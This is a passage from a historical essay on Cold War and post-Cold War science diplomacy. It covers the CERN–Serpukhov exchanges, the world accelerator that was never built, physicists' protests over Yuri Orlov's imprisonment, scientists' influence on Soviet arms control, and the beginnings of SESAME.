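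Panoutsopoulos, in *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*, treats Mirabelle and the computers as assets that governments, scientific organisations and intelligence agencies used in diplomacy. The computers caused serious friction within the West, although the project was meant to bring East and West together. The memorandum shows that Kissinger found the sale useful as a gesture, but not that the physicists' work had changed his view of Soviet intentions.

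### The American response

American physicists also wanted to use the Soviet accelerator, but their government was slower to reach an agreement. Under a 1959 arrangement, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged nuclear scientists, and each insisted on receiving equivalent specialists, resources and information in return. Secrecy in many American laboratories made such exchanges harder to arrange. CERN's member states had also asked for reciprocity with Dubna, but by 1967 CERN was willing to supply expensive equipment without demanding the same in return.

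Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a joint experiment at Serpukhov in 1966, and in 1967 he suggested wider cooperation in terms much like those of the CERN agreement. By then Soviet officials saw Europe as the better partner. The talks stalled in 1968 and resumed the following year.

The first long stay came in 1970, when six physicists from the University of California, Los Angeles, spent six months at Protvino with their families. Arthur Liberman, then a young postdoctoral researcher in the group, recalls in *Cold War particle-physics collaborations* (Liberman, 2020) working through the Russian winter with Russians, Uzbeks, Poles and a Romanian and making friends among them. Some of the group later repeated the experiment in the United States.

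On 30 November 1970 the Soviet and American governments signed a five-year agreement between IHEP and the new National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, later called Fermilab. The Soviet Union would send equipment and seven scientists to Illinois for a year, and in return the United States would provide equipment and seven scientists for work at IHEP.

Liberman notes that his experiment took place two years before Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow, which some historians treat as the start of détente. The timing does not show that physicists led the politicians, because officials of the two states had negotiated for years to arrange Liberman's visit, and he thought the Soviet side was keen to show off its accelerator and its new science city.

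Hof and colleagues call the American attitude "jealousy", by which they mean fear of losing influence over an increasingly independent European physics community. Their best evidence is Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Handler was annoyed that Soviet and European physicists had been meeting every year since 1967 without Americans, and he was worried about CERN's plans for a 300 GeV accelerator. In 1970 he proposed that Soviet and American scientists study the next generation of accelerators together, without the Europeans. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy, rejected the bilateral working group in June 1971. Soviet physicists could get more from CERN and from the Americans by dealing with both.

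The Americans had motives besides rivalry. Paul McDaniel, the Atomic Energy Commission's research director, thought that experience at Serpukhov's energies would help the United States plan its own 200 GeV machine. But the European lead gave American physicists an argument for money and access that officials understood. The competition also made IHEP's managers more willing to admit foreigners, since they could play the Europeans and Americans off against each other.

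### The protocol of 1975

On 1 March 1972 the American accelerator reached 200 GeV, and the Soviet machine lost its main attraction. CERN was also preparing to build the Super Proton Synchrotron, a 300 GeV accelerator. Soviet physicists now wanted access to a Western machine, and CERN could set the terms.

CERN's terms were much less generous than in 1967. At a meeting in May 1974, the Italian delegate wanted the Soviet side to share the cost, and CERN's director-general, Willibald Jentschke, said that Soviet teams should contribute equipment. CERN's managers also wanted a formal text that settled every detail, because they expected trouble from the inflexible Soviet bureaucracy. If seven years of joint work had built trust between the institutions, one might expect a looser contract the second time. The stricter contract was probably due mostly to CERN's stronger bargaining position, but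 it is hard to count as a sign of growing trust.

CERN's managers had put off the renewal until they could see how the European security conference would turn out. CERN and the Soviet representatives signed a protocol to the 1967 agreement on 10 July 1975, about three weeks before the heads of government met in Helsinki for the conference's final signature. The protocol gave Soviet physicists access to the new accelerator. Jentschke compared cooperation to vodka, saying that it becomes a habit once the taste is acquired.

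In this case, politics influenced scientific collaboration. CERN adjusted its timetable to the conference, but Hof and colleagues report no government changing its position there because of CERN. They conclude that decisions about collaboration reflected the political climate. The physicists kept some freedom, since they prepared the details during the delay and could sign quickly once the outlook was clear.

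### What came of it

The agreement produced scientific results. A joint team from IHEP and CERN first counted the particles produced when Soviet protons struck targets inside the ring. It then measured total cross-sections, which express how likely two particles are to interact. Physicists already knew the values below 30 GeV. Above that energy most cross-sections stayed constant, but the cross-section for positive kaons on protons rose by a few per cent between 15 and 55 GeV. Physicists named this the "Serpukhov effect". Later experiments at CERN and Fermilab found the same rise for all hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons and kaons. Mirabelle took more than three million pictures.

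In November 1967 Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian member of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, called the venture "of a political rather than scientific nature" and warned that he would have difficulty persuading Italian authorities to invest a large sum if the return in physics was "doubtful". The Serpukhov effect suggests that he was too pessimistic, but his doubts were more justified for the most expensive equipment. The early measurements at targets inside the ring did not need CERN's ejection system, which the partners formally inaugurated on 8 June 1972, three months after the American machine had overtaken IHEP's as the world's most powerful accelerator. Mirabelle had operated for only about nine months before the American machine took the lead.

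By 1973 Yves Goldschmidt-Clermont, who coordinated the exchange for CERN, considered its diplomatic and institutional side at least as valuable as its scientific results. CERN kept the exchange going even though scientific interest in working at Soviet facilities was falling. This supports Bernardini's description of the motive, but it doesn't show that the policy worked.

Working relations survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. In April 1969, months after the invasion, CERN's Léon van Hove told American colleagues that the Europeans were satisfied with the collaboration. Both sides had kept their commitments, although each still needed what the other was supplying. Some personal ties outlasted the machine's importance. In the late 1990s members of the Saclay team, many of them pensioners, returned to Protvino with their families to celebrate Mirabelle's anniversary, though people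 with bad memories of the place were presumably less likely to go. The town displayed the chamber's piston in a square that it renamed after Mirabelle.

According to CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999), the 1967 agreement "opened the door to wider East-West collaboration in general". It probably did so among accelerator laboratories, because the Americans followed with a similar agreement. The American agreement is also the clearest case of the project influencing a government, which it did through rivalry between allies. The decision to allow the computer sale concerned IHEP directly, but Britain's commercial interests and Nixon's wider policy towards Moscow are at least as likely to explain it as the project is.

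No decision on arms or borders can be traced to the work at Serpukhov. At the inauguration in June 1972, Petrosyants compared the collaboration with Nixon's recent visit to the Soviet Union, but he did not show that one had led to the other. A year later Nixon and Brezhnev included joint work at their countries' accelerators in an agreement that also covered nuclear disarmament and cultural exchange. The news made CERN staff worry that the two superpowers would leave Europe out.

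## The world accelerator that was never built

CERN and the Soviet laboratories each owned their accelerators and let the other side use them. Some physicists wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe to pay for and run a single accelerator together. *The Mirage of the World Accelerator for World Peace* (Kolb and Hoddeson, 1992) traces this idea from the 1950s until American physicists gave it up in 1983.

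### Wilson's first attempts

In July 1959 IUPAP's commission on particle physics met in Kiev, discussed a world accelerator and set up a study committee of Americans and Europeans from both blocs. Governments were briefly interested. On 24 November the heads of the American and Soviet atomic energy agencies agreed to exchange small groups of scientists and considered designing and building a large new accelerator. The following spring five American physicists were instructed to explore the idea in the Soviet Union. One of them was Robert Wilson of Cornell University, later the first director of the National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois.

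They set out on 11 May 1960. Ten days earlier Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit soon collapsed. Kolb and Hoddeson believe the opportunity was lost then.

That August Wilson tried again without the governments, calling some 30 leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg and Robert Oppenheimer, to an unofficial meeting. They concluded that a 1,000 GeV accelerator, with about 30 times the energy of the largest then running, could be built for about $1 billion. In 1961 John Adams of CERN asked colleagues from CERN, Dubna and the United States to discuss the project. They got as far as considering Adams as director, with a Soviet and an American physicist as associates. A CERN observer who had visited the United States judged that "the main breakthrough required is political", in notes that Hof and colleagues found in CERN's archives.

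Another attempt, in 1964, had White House approval. According to the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, it failed partly because the Soviet side feared that supporting an international machine might rule out its national programme. The Soviet Union was then building an accelerator near Serpukhov.

### Handler, Keldysh and the Morges meeting

Soviet and western European laboratory directors began a series of seminars in Riga in 1967 that gave them a regular place to discuss a world accelerator. In 1970, Philip Handler of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed that Soviet and American scientists study future accelerators without the Europeans, which would have made the world accelerator a project of the two superpowers.

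Handler's complaint that the seminars left out Americans may have been out of date. Hof and colleagues say Americans were first invited in 1971, but Lock wrote in 1975 that American scientists had attended the third seminar, in Tbilisi, Georgia, in September 1969.

Keldysh, the Soviet Academy's president, rejected the plan in June 1971 and so kept both CERN and the Americans as partners. He wrote to Handler that a meeting was meant only to start widening exchanges in general.

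Five weeks after this refusal, Victor Weisskopf, CERN's former director-general, blamed the wrong side when he complained to the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission about "Russian insistence on bilateral action".

The directors met that September at Morges, near Lausanne. The 45 participants came in equal numbers from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe. They agreed to form a study group along the lines that Handler and Keldysh had discussed, but with the Europeans in it, including CERN, which Handler had tried to bypass.

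### From a World Physics Institute to the Very Big Accelerator

In a February 1974 letter to CERN's director-general, Wilson proposed instead to merge IHEP, CERN and his own laboratory into a World Physics Institute, with a "super-council" over the three branches. Nobody would have to choose a site, since all three already existed, but each side would have to give an outside body authority over a laboratory it had already paid for and could run alone. The plan left out smaller laboratories. Wilson later settled for less, and in his memoirs he called the sum of the collaborations between national laboratories "a kind of world laboratory".

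Others still wanted a single machine. About 50 leading physicists met in New Orleans in March 1975, under the terms of the Nixon–Brezhnev agreement of 1973. According to Wilson, impassioned speeches for a worldwide CERN interrupted the discussions. Leon Lederman of Columbia University proposed a collider with beams of 5 TeV each (a TeV is 1,000 GeV). He named the project the Very Big Accelerator, or VBA, because "World Laboratory" made the Soviet physicists uneasy (Lederman 1977, *VBA*). The planners had grown impatient with meetings that produced only talk, but the participants recommended another study group.

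That group met at Serpukhov in May 1976. According to Adams's *Introductory Remarks to the Open Meeting of the Second Workshop of ICFA*, its report concluded that the next generation of machines was within the means of the separate regions and that the VBA would come after those machines. Everyone could support a world accelerator on those terms without giving up anything at home.

IUPAP then created the International Committee for Future Accelerators (ICFA) to plan the VBA. The United States, the Soviet Union and CERN's member states as a group had three seats each. Dubna's other members shared one seat, and the rest of the world shared another. ICFA's workshops in 1978 and 1979 settled on a proton collider with two beams of 20 TeV. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov delayed the next workshop until 1981. That year Adams, by then ICFA's chairman,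 drafted an agreement on how to organise the project, but it still had no funding.

### An American supercollider

By this time many American physicists were more worried about CERN than about the Soviet Union. In 1980 the chairman of the US government's advisory panel on particle physics wrote that without more money the American programme would "inevitably lose its eminence". GAO (1980), an audit for Congress, also treated maintaining American leadership as the programme's aim. In January 1983 CERN announced the discovery of the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force.

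Lederman, who now ran Wilson's old laboratory, had proposed an American machine with the VBA's energy in July 1982, while still a member of ICFA. He pictured it in the desert, used by physicists from all over the world. The following spring his staff finished installing a ring of superconducting magnets, which made a much larger accelerator look affordable. In July 1983 the advisory panel recommended that the United States build the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), with beams of up to 20 TeV, for less than 2 billion dollars. The specifications came from ICFA's workshops, and several people had worked on both designs.

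ICFA's other members felt that the Americans had taken over the VBA without warning them. The Americans answered that the VBA was by definition a machine no single region could afford, so if the United States could pay for the SSC, it was not the VBA. They added that CERN had done the same when it chose to build its own large electron–positron collider, which was close to what ICFA had wanted for the world. The complaint about the lack of warning was only partly fair, since Adams and CERN's Carlo Rubbia had both sat on the American subpanel.

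The SSC needed foreign money after all, and the resentment of 1983 made it harder to raise. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, when construction was under way in Texas. Riordan (2016) lists cost overruns, the lack of significant foreign contributions and the end of the Cold War among the main reasons usually given. According to *Accelerators Beyond The Tevatron?*, three machines were due to start operating around 1995: the SSC, a Soviet accelerator called UNK and CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Only the LHC was finished. Physicists from outside Europe joined it by agreement with CERN, whose member states own it.

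### Why exchange lasted and joint ownership did not

Lederman's 1977 paper is the frankest account of the difficulties, because he listed them even though he wanted the machine built. He estimated that the United States, western Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan together spent about $145 million a year on building accelerators. The VBA would cost about $1 billion over a decade, or $100 million a year. If budgets did not grow, that would leave $45 million a year for all other accelerators in those regions, less than western Europe alone was spending. Lederman admitted that governments might also use the VBA as an excuse to withhold money from projects nearer home. The exchange agreements of 1967 and 1970 required no such cuts. They gave physicists the use of a foreign machine for the cost of some equipment and travel.

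Choosing a site had already caused trouble between allies. It delayed the American laboratory in Illinois by several years and, in Lederman's words, "almost aborted" CERN's 300 GeV accelerator. Britain, the second-largest contributor to CERN, at first refused to take part in that project, and CERN finally put the machine next to its existing laboratory. For the VBA, Lederman thought it best to rule out the United States and the Soviet Union as sites from the start. The two governments would then have paid a large share of the cost of a laboratory without getting the jobs, contracts or prestige of hosting it.

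Partners in the VBA would also have had to agree on a director, national quotas for staff and users, whose courts had jurisdiction over the site, and which countries could join. Lederman wanted to avoid arguments over Cuba, China, Iraq and Israel by admitting any member of the United Nations that trained enough physicists. His rule would have kept out Switzerland, CERN's host, which did not join the United Nations until 2002. Exchanges did not require anyone to settle such questions, because each laboratory still governed itself.

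Lederman hoped that large investments by all the major powers would protect the laboratory from their quarrels, because the more they had spent, the more they would lose by wrecking it. But a government that invests in a shared machine also has more to lose if its partners shut it out, which was the Soviet objection to joining CERN in 1955. Countries in an exchange could end it and still have their own accelerators.

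A laboratory that lent its accelerator to foreigners could show off its lead, as IHEP did with visitors from CERN and America, but a world laboratory would have given no single country that prestige. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said of the SSC that whoever built it would become "the new world center in high-energy physics". He accepted that a group of nations might build it, but he supported an American project.

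Kolb and Hoddeson give most weight to the slowness of international planning, which let regional projects keep overtaking it. Once new technology and a recovering economy made the machine seem affordable to one country, the main argument for sharing it was gone. This explanation fits the dates better than Cold War hostility does. The U-2 affair and Afghanistan delayed the planners, but the decision that ended the VBA resulted from competition between the United States and its western European allies. Rivals can agree to own a machine jointly, as Russia, the United States, China and others have done with the ITER fusion reactor in France. In particle physics, however, each of the main powers could still afford, or thought it could afford, a frontier machine of its own.

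### Did the directors come to trust each other?

On a more favourable reading, the meetings mattered more than the machine. The laboratory directors kept meeting for decades and told each other their plans. In September 1968, weeks after Soviet tanks entered Prague, 26 people attended the second seminar, in Austria.

ICFA's rules for sharing accelerators are better evidence of trust than attendance, because they required laboratories to give something up. Under the 1980 guidelines, described in *The International Committee for Future Accelerators (ICFA)* (Bhat and Rubinstein, 2018), laboratories should choose experiments on scientific merit, feasibility, the team's ability and the available resources, and should not charge visiting groups for running the accelerator. According to Kolb and Hoddeson, the major laboratories had adopted such rules by 1981. A director who gives foreigners free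 time on an expensive machine relies on other directors to do the same, though no treaty compels them to. The hosts did receive detectors and skilled people in return.

The two serious disputes are less encouraging. Weisskopf had known the head of IHEP since at least 1964, yet in 1971 he was quick to suspect the Russians of a manoeuvre that an American had started. In 1983, western Europeans and Japanese who had spent years planning the VBA with American colleagues felt that those colleagues had gone behind their backs.

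ICFA survived the second quarrel by dropping the question that had caused it. After a seminar on the SSC in May 1984, ICFA's chairman declared that the committee's role was not "arbitrating among various national or regional options". The aims it adopted in 1985, which *ICFA Report* (Campana, 2025) still gives as its mandate, include promoting collaboration and exchanging information, but omit the original task of working out how to build and use a world accelerator. The directors could rely on each other for news and access to machines, but they had not learned to trust each other with a decision that would take a project away from one of them.

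They came closer to that after the Cold War. In the early 2000s physicists had two competing technologies for a new linear collider. A panel under ICFA's authority chose one in 2004, and Bhat and Rubinstein, who have both served as ICFA's secretary, write that the field quickly united behind the choice. Getting governments to pay for the collider was harder. The VBA had faced a similar problem in 1982, when an American panel praised ICFA's work on it but advised against spending significant money on it. The linear collider's designers published a complete technical design in 2013, and five years later there was still no agreement on who would pay to build it.

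## Protest, imprisoned physicists and influence on Soviet policy

### After the invasion of Czechoslovakia

In August 1968 Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia and ended the liberal reforms known as the Prague Spring. Sixty-two physicists met in Geneva on 26 September and founded the European Physical Society. Representatives of 18 national physical societies, from both sides of the Iron Curtain, signed its constitution. Its first president was Gilberto Bernardini, who had called CERN's venture at Serpukhov more political than scientific.

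The invasion affected what the founders wanted from the society. In *Crafting Europe from CERN to Dubna*, Lalli (2021) found from the founders' papers that many western members came to see the society as a way to spread liberal-democratic values in Eastern Europe. They also used it to support a physicist in Czechoslovakia who faced political discrimination.

Exchanges between laboratories also continued. CERN's member states did not order a break, though they later did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Physics Today's *Orlov trial in perspective* (1978), the American particle physicist Robert Marshak recalled that Czechoslovakia and the Vietnam War had caused recriminations between Soviet and American scientists, but "no basic slackening of the exchange programs". He had seen something similar after the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. Soviet physicists missed the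 next year's conference at Rochester, New York, but in 1958 physicists from around the world came to Kiev.

At CERN, staying silent about politics helped to keep the exchanges going. Staff rules from 1955 required employees to get the director-general's approval for political activity, and from 1968 they still had to inform him in advance. In 1972 about 1,200 people, between a quarter and a third of the staff, signed a petition asking their governments to press the United States to stop bombing North Vietnam. Managers and national delegates prevented its publication as a CERN petition, and the governments never received it. *The Protest that Never Was* (Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, 2024) argues that the managers restricted such campaigns partly to protect CERN's relations with its American and Soviet partners. The exchanges' survival after 1968 is limited evidence of trust, because the partners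 had avoided the subjects most likely to divide them.

### The arrest and trial of Yuri Orlov

Georges Charpak, one of the three physicists who drafted the Vietnam petition, later helped to lead a protest over Yuri Orlov, a Soviet accelerator physicist, which was harder to keep quiet. In 1956 Orlov condemned the Stalin years at a party meeting in his Moscow institute and lost his job and party membership. He moved to Armenia, where he designed an electron synchrotron, and returned to Moscow in 1972. The following year he wrote to Leonid Brezhnev that the isolation of Soviet scientists from their western colleagues was one cause of the country's intellectual backwardness.

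In May 1976 Orlov and Lyudmila Alexeyeva founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to publicise Soviet violations of the human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki accords. The KGB arrested Orlov in February 1977.

Hsia reported in *Professors Protest Dissident's Arrest* that some 220 physicists in Europe and the United States sent a telegram of concern to the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The vice-president, Anatoly Logunov, had been director of IHEP when CERN negotiated access to its accelerator. The telegram was therefore a chance for western physicists to use any influence that ten years of cooperation had given them with a senior Soviet official. But Orlov stayed in prison, and on 18 May 1978 a Moscow court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile. The CIA reported at the time that the court had limited access to the trial and refused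 to let him call defence witnesses.

The American reaction was immediate. Physics Today's *US physicists protest in response to Orlov sentence* (1978) describes what happened over the next few days:

- Nineteen members of an American delegation voted unanimously not to attend a symposium in Moscow on the theory of condensed matter. It was due to open four days after the sentence.
- Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard cancelled a visit to the Soviet Academy. He told its president that he knew the Academy had no control over the courts, but that its "complete silence" had been conspicuous.
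- Marshak cancelled a trip to a seminar and reminded Logunov that he had reopened scientific exchanges between their countries in 1956.
- Six nuclear physicists postponed a tour of Soviet institutes.
- The directors of the six American high-energy physics laboratories, including Robert Wilson and Wolfgang Panofsky, wrote to Brezhnev and to the heads of the main Soviet laboratories in the field. They urged them to seek Orlov's release and warned of a "chilling effect" on collaboration.

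### Why friendship made the protest stronger

Physicists protested more strongly over one man's prison sentence than they had over the Soviet killings in Budapest or the occupation of Prague. According to Marshak, scientists had regarded the invasions as impersonal acts of state, which they could separate from their relations with colleagues. The dissident trials were different because the defendants were "colleagues whom we know and respect", punished for defending the open communication on which science depends. Marshak also resented that the Soviet Union did not admit foreign observers to these trials, although President Nixon had agreed to let Soviet observers attend the trial of the American activist Angela Davis.

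Personal contact had given western scientists a reason to be angry with the Soviet government, though not with Soviet scientists. The six nuclear physicists explained their decision in a letter to the directors of eight Soviet institutes, and Physics Today printed the letter as *Soviet boycott by US physicists over Orlov*. They wrote that American physicists had "a very high regard" for Soviet scientists, but that the Soviet government's repression had eroded the good will that joint programmes needed. Joint work between the institutions had suffered even though individual scientists still trusted each other.

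### CERN's answer

Several physicists at CERN knew Orlov personally. They set up a Yuri Orlov Committee, with Charpak among its founders, which questioned the collaboration with the Soviet Union and sought support from leading politicians in the member states, according to CERN Courier's *Yuri Orlov 1924–2020* (2020).

The member states' delegates treated the matter much as they had the Vietnam petition. In June 1978, and again in 1981, they kept the question of whether Soviet human rights abuses should affect the exchanges off the Council's agenda and decided to discuss it only outside official meetings. Hof, Ienna and Turchetti write that the campaign seriously endangered the exchange programme about a year later. But CERN wanted access to the UNK, the accelerator that IHEP was planning. In December 1982 the delegates recommended that cooperation continue, and the Council extended it the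 following June.

From 1983, as Hof and colleagues note, the programme even expanded to several other Soviet institutes, including the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, which had dismissed Orlov in 1956. He was in the labour camp when CERN began this exchange with his former employer. The institutions had shown that they could keep their commitments in a political crisis, but they did so by treating a colleague's imprisonment as outside their official responsibilities.

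### Sergei Polikanov's family

Physics Today reported in June 1979 that Sergei Polikanov, a nuclear physicist at Dubna, had planned an experiment at CERN in 1976 and asked to take his family. The Soviet authorities refused, presumably to make sure that he would come back. CERN's visitors had been taking their families to Dubna since the early 1960s, so the two sides were not exchanging people on equal terms.

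In 1977 Polikanov told western reporters about the refusal. He kept his job but felt cut off from scientific work. The American Physical Society awarded him a prize for his part in discovering a form of nuclear fission, but the authorities would not let him travel to Washington in April 1978 to receive it. After Orlov's trial he wrote what he called a "not very polite" letter to Brezhnev, saying he could no longer live in a totalitarian system. That September he received a one-way exit visa.

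Neither JINR nor CERN could guarantee that a physicist could travel with his wife and children, because the Soviet government controlled the passports.

### Boycott or contact

By mid-1979 more than 2,400 American scientists had signed one of two pledges, either to withhold all cooperation with the Soviet Union or to restrict it severely. The pledges would stand until the Soviet government released Orlov and Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer scientist convicted two months after Orlov. The organisers, Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky, opposed any expansion of the exchanges but did not want to end all contact. They also objected to sharing technology in fields where the United States was well ahead and would get little in return.

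Supporters of restrictions thought that the Soviet government valued the exchanges and would make concessions to keep them. Edward Lozansky, a physicist who had emigrated in 1977, pointed out that the government hand-picked the scientists it sent abroad, so American hosts might underestimate these scientists' influence at home. He argued that a boycott would give them a reason to speak up for their imprisoned colleagues. Polikanov also favoured large-scale restrictions, but left the details to the Americans.

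One opponent was David Pines, the American chairman of a joint working group on physics, who said that his colleagues disagreed about the best response but all thought organised boycotts unsuitable. Contact was scientifically useful and also gave visitors a chance to help. Several members of the group had attended meetings of dissident scientists while in the Soviet Union on official business, which they could not have done from home.

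Others supported protest as an immediate response but not as a permanent policy. Leo Kadanoff of the University of Chicago had voted to cancel the Moscow symposium when the sentence was, in his words, "a fresh wound". A year later he wanted normal scientific relations again, although he still disliked many Soviet policies. His group was planning a workshop in Soviet Armenia that autumn.

Neither side could point to much success. The boycott did not free Orlov, and neither did the Academy officials whom western physicists had known for years. A little evidence suggests that Moscow noticed the protests. A Soviet radio broadcast attacked the pledges and insisted that Soviet science did not need American help. In early 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US government cut its own exchange programmes. One State Department official, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent*,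 had the impression that Soviet leaders had expected these cuts but took protests from scientists more seriously.

The two governments kept human rights separate from arms control. In July 1978 the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, condemned the trials of Shcharansky and another dissident and asked several officials to cancel trips to the Soviet Union. But he said he would keep negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, because peace depended on them.

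### How Orlov came to be freed

Orlov served his full seven years in the camp and was in exile in Siberia when the Soviet government released him in 1986. Secretary of State George Shultz announced the release on 30 September. The Los Angeles Times reported it alongside the cases of Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist who had just left the Soviet Union, and Gennady Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who had pleaded no contest to spying and had to leave the United States. Orlov's release therefore appeared to be part of a prisoner exchange.

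Soviet records give a different explanation. The National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020) draws on notes of a Politburo meeting on 22 September. President Reagan had agreed to meet Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik on condition that Daniloff go free and the Soviet side respond positively to a list of 25 dissidents. Gorbachev chose only Orlov from the list and told the Politburo that they should not agree to more than Daniloff and Orlov in one month, because "the people will not understand us".

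Gorbachev freed Orlov to get a summit. Nine years of campaigning by physicists may have helped put Orlov on the American list and may be why Gorbachev picked him, but the notes link the decision to Reagan's conditions, not to scientific exchanges. Orlov went to Cornell University and spent a sabbatical at CERN in 1988 and 1989.

### Evangelista's case for influence

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the most thorough case that contacts between scientists changed Soviet policy. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he used Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet decisions on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concluded that international networks of scientists, physicians and other activists sometimes played a crucial part by encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. The best known of these networks was Pugwash,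 a series of conferences at which scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons.

Evangelista (1995) argues in *The paradox of state strength* that the structure of the secretive Soviet dictatorship could help foreign scientists influence its policy. Few people in the Soviet Union were free to discuss military policy, so outsiders could supply information and ideas that its leaders lacked. Those leaders were hard to reach, but a scientist who convinced one of them did not also have to convince a parliament. Evangelista found that when the Communist Party lost its monopoly on power after 1989, the scientists' networks became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them carried out.

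Missile defence is one of Evangelista's main examples. A system that shoots down incoming missiles can threaten an opponent who relies on being able to retaliate, even though it looks harmless. The opponent may build more missiles to get through. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book in *The End of the Cold War*, describes how Evangelista traces the spread of this idea and its contribution to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

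In the early 1980s, groups from the American and Soviet academies discussed arms control. According to a November 1989 article in Physics Today, their talks helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983. That month the government also proposed a treaty at the United Nations that owed much to a draft by two American physicists, Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. Gottfried had been on the executive committee of Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky, and restricting cooperation in physics did not prevent him from helping to shape a Soviet proposal on weapons.

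### The seismometers in Kazakhstan

The details are clearest for nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty had banned tests everywhere except underground. The United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would be spies. Another, technical objection was that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, so that distant instruments would miss it or mistake it for a small earthquake.

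In the summer of 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, but Reagan did not join him. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* reports that an international organisation of legislators commissioned the American seismologist Charles Archambeau to design a way to verify a test ban. He proposed clusters of seismic stations around each side's test sites, because instruments close to an explosion can detect much weaker signals.

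Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, had a similar idea. That October he told an American colleague in Copenhagen that his government would be willing to let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, raised $1 million from foundations, and Archambeau recruited university seismologists. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) reports that they were already working in Kazakhstan by July 1986, when Velikhov brought scientists from several countries to meet Gorbachev in Moscow. The seismologists sent the meeting their first recordings, which showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests.

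Christopher Paine, who was involved in the project, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that he set up a display about the stations outside the U.S. House chamber, where members would pass it on their way to vote on a test-ban amendment.

The Soviet government had opened one of its most secret places to citizens of a rival state, after decades of refusing inspections. This was a greater risk than any it took at Dubna or Serpukhov, although the instruments had no Soviet explosions to record while the moratorium lasted. The scientists had shown how each government could check on the other, which made trust less necessary, but they had not persuaded the two governments to trust each other.

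### How much did the scientists change?

Critics can object that Soviet leaders chose whom to listen to. Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's circle of advisers before Gorbachev took power in 1985, and according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, Gorbachev and his liberal advisers already wanted to end the nuclear arms race. Gorbachev may have welcomed foreign scientists because they supported a policy he had already chosen. Evangelista's findings are consistent with this objection, because if the networks needed a powerful leader to carry out their ideas, that leader had to be inclined to agree with them.

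Gorbachev had other reasons for his policy. Snyder (1988) argued that his economic reforms required more trade, a cheaper military and stable relations with the West. His new ideas about security suited that programme, and the Soviet military had lost much of its power to resist them. Many American conservatives credited Reagan, saying his military spending had forced a nearly bankrupt Soviet Union to give way. Abrams rejects this view and sides with Evangelista, but claims only that the Soviet positions were "at least in part" the work of scientists and other activists.

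The written evidence is limited. In March 1994 Evangelista told the peace researcher Metta Spencer that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to her notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Participants fill some of the gaps from memory, but they have reason to rate their own work highly. In The Russian Quest for Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov* (1997), Velikhov called the halt to anti-satellite tests "a very important success story".

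Scientists probably affected how Gorbachev pursued arms control more than whether he did. Economic trouble can explain why he wanted to spend less on weapons, but it doesn't explain why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. For that he needed a workable plan, people to carry it out and an adviser who knew them, and scientists supplied all three.

Almost none of this happened through accelerator laboratories. The people who reached Soviet leaders did so through Pugwash, the academies' arms control groups and the seismic project, all of which dealt directly with weapons. Some particle physicists also worked on arms control, and friendships from particle physics may have made introductions easier. CERN as an institution kept its distance from Pugwash and never hosted one of its conferences, although some CERN physicists took part in Pugwash and a local Pugwash group met at the laboratory.

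## Building SESAME among states that do not recognise one another, 1995–2017

The physicists who proposed SESAME had a political purpose from the start, and the Oslo peace process gave them an opportunity to pursue it. In 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed the first of the Oslo Accords, interim agreements that many people expected to lead to a Palestinian state. Soon afterwards Sergio Fubini, an Italian theorist at CERN, told his Israeli colleague Eliezer Rabinovici in a corridor that it was time to test "your idealism".

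In *From dreams to beams*, Rabinovici (2023) recalls forming a committee with others to build scientific contacts in the Middle East. Officials in Cairo told them that President Hosni Mubarak had decided to keep politics out of scientific work with Israel.

### From a tent in Dahab to a second-hand machine

The committee and Egypt's minister for higher education, Venice Gouda, organised a meeting at Dahab, on the Red Sea coast, from 19 to 26 November 1995. About 100 scientists gathered in a large Bedouin tent. Gouda asked everyone to stand in silence for Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, whom an Israeli extremist had murdered earlier that month. This was a notable gesture from an Arab minister, although Egypt had been at peace with Israel since 1979 and the Egyptian president had already approved the contacts.

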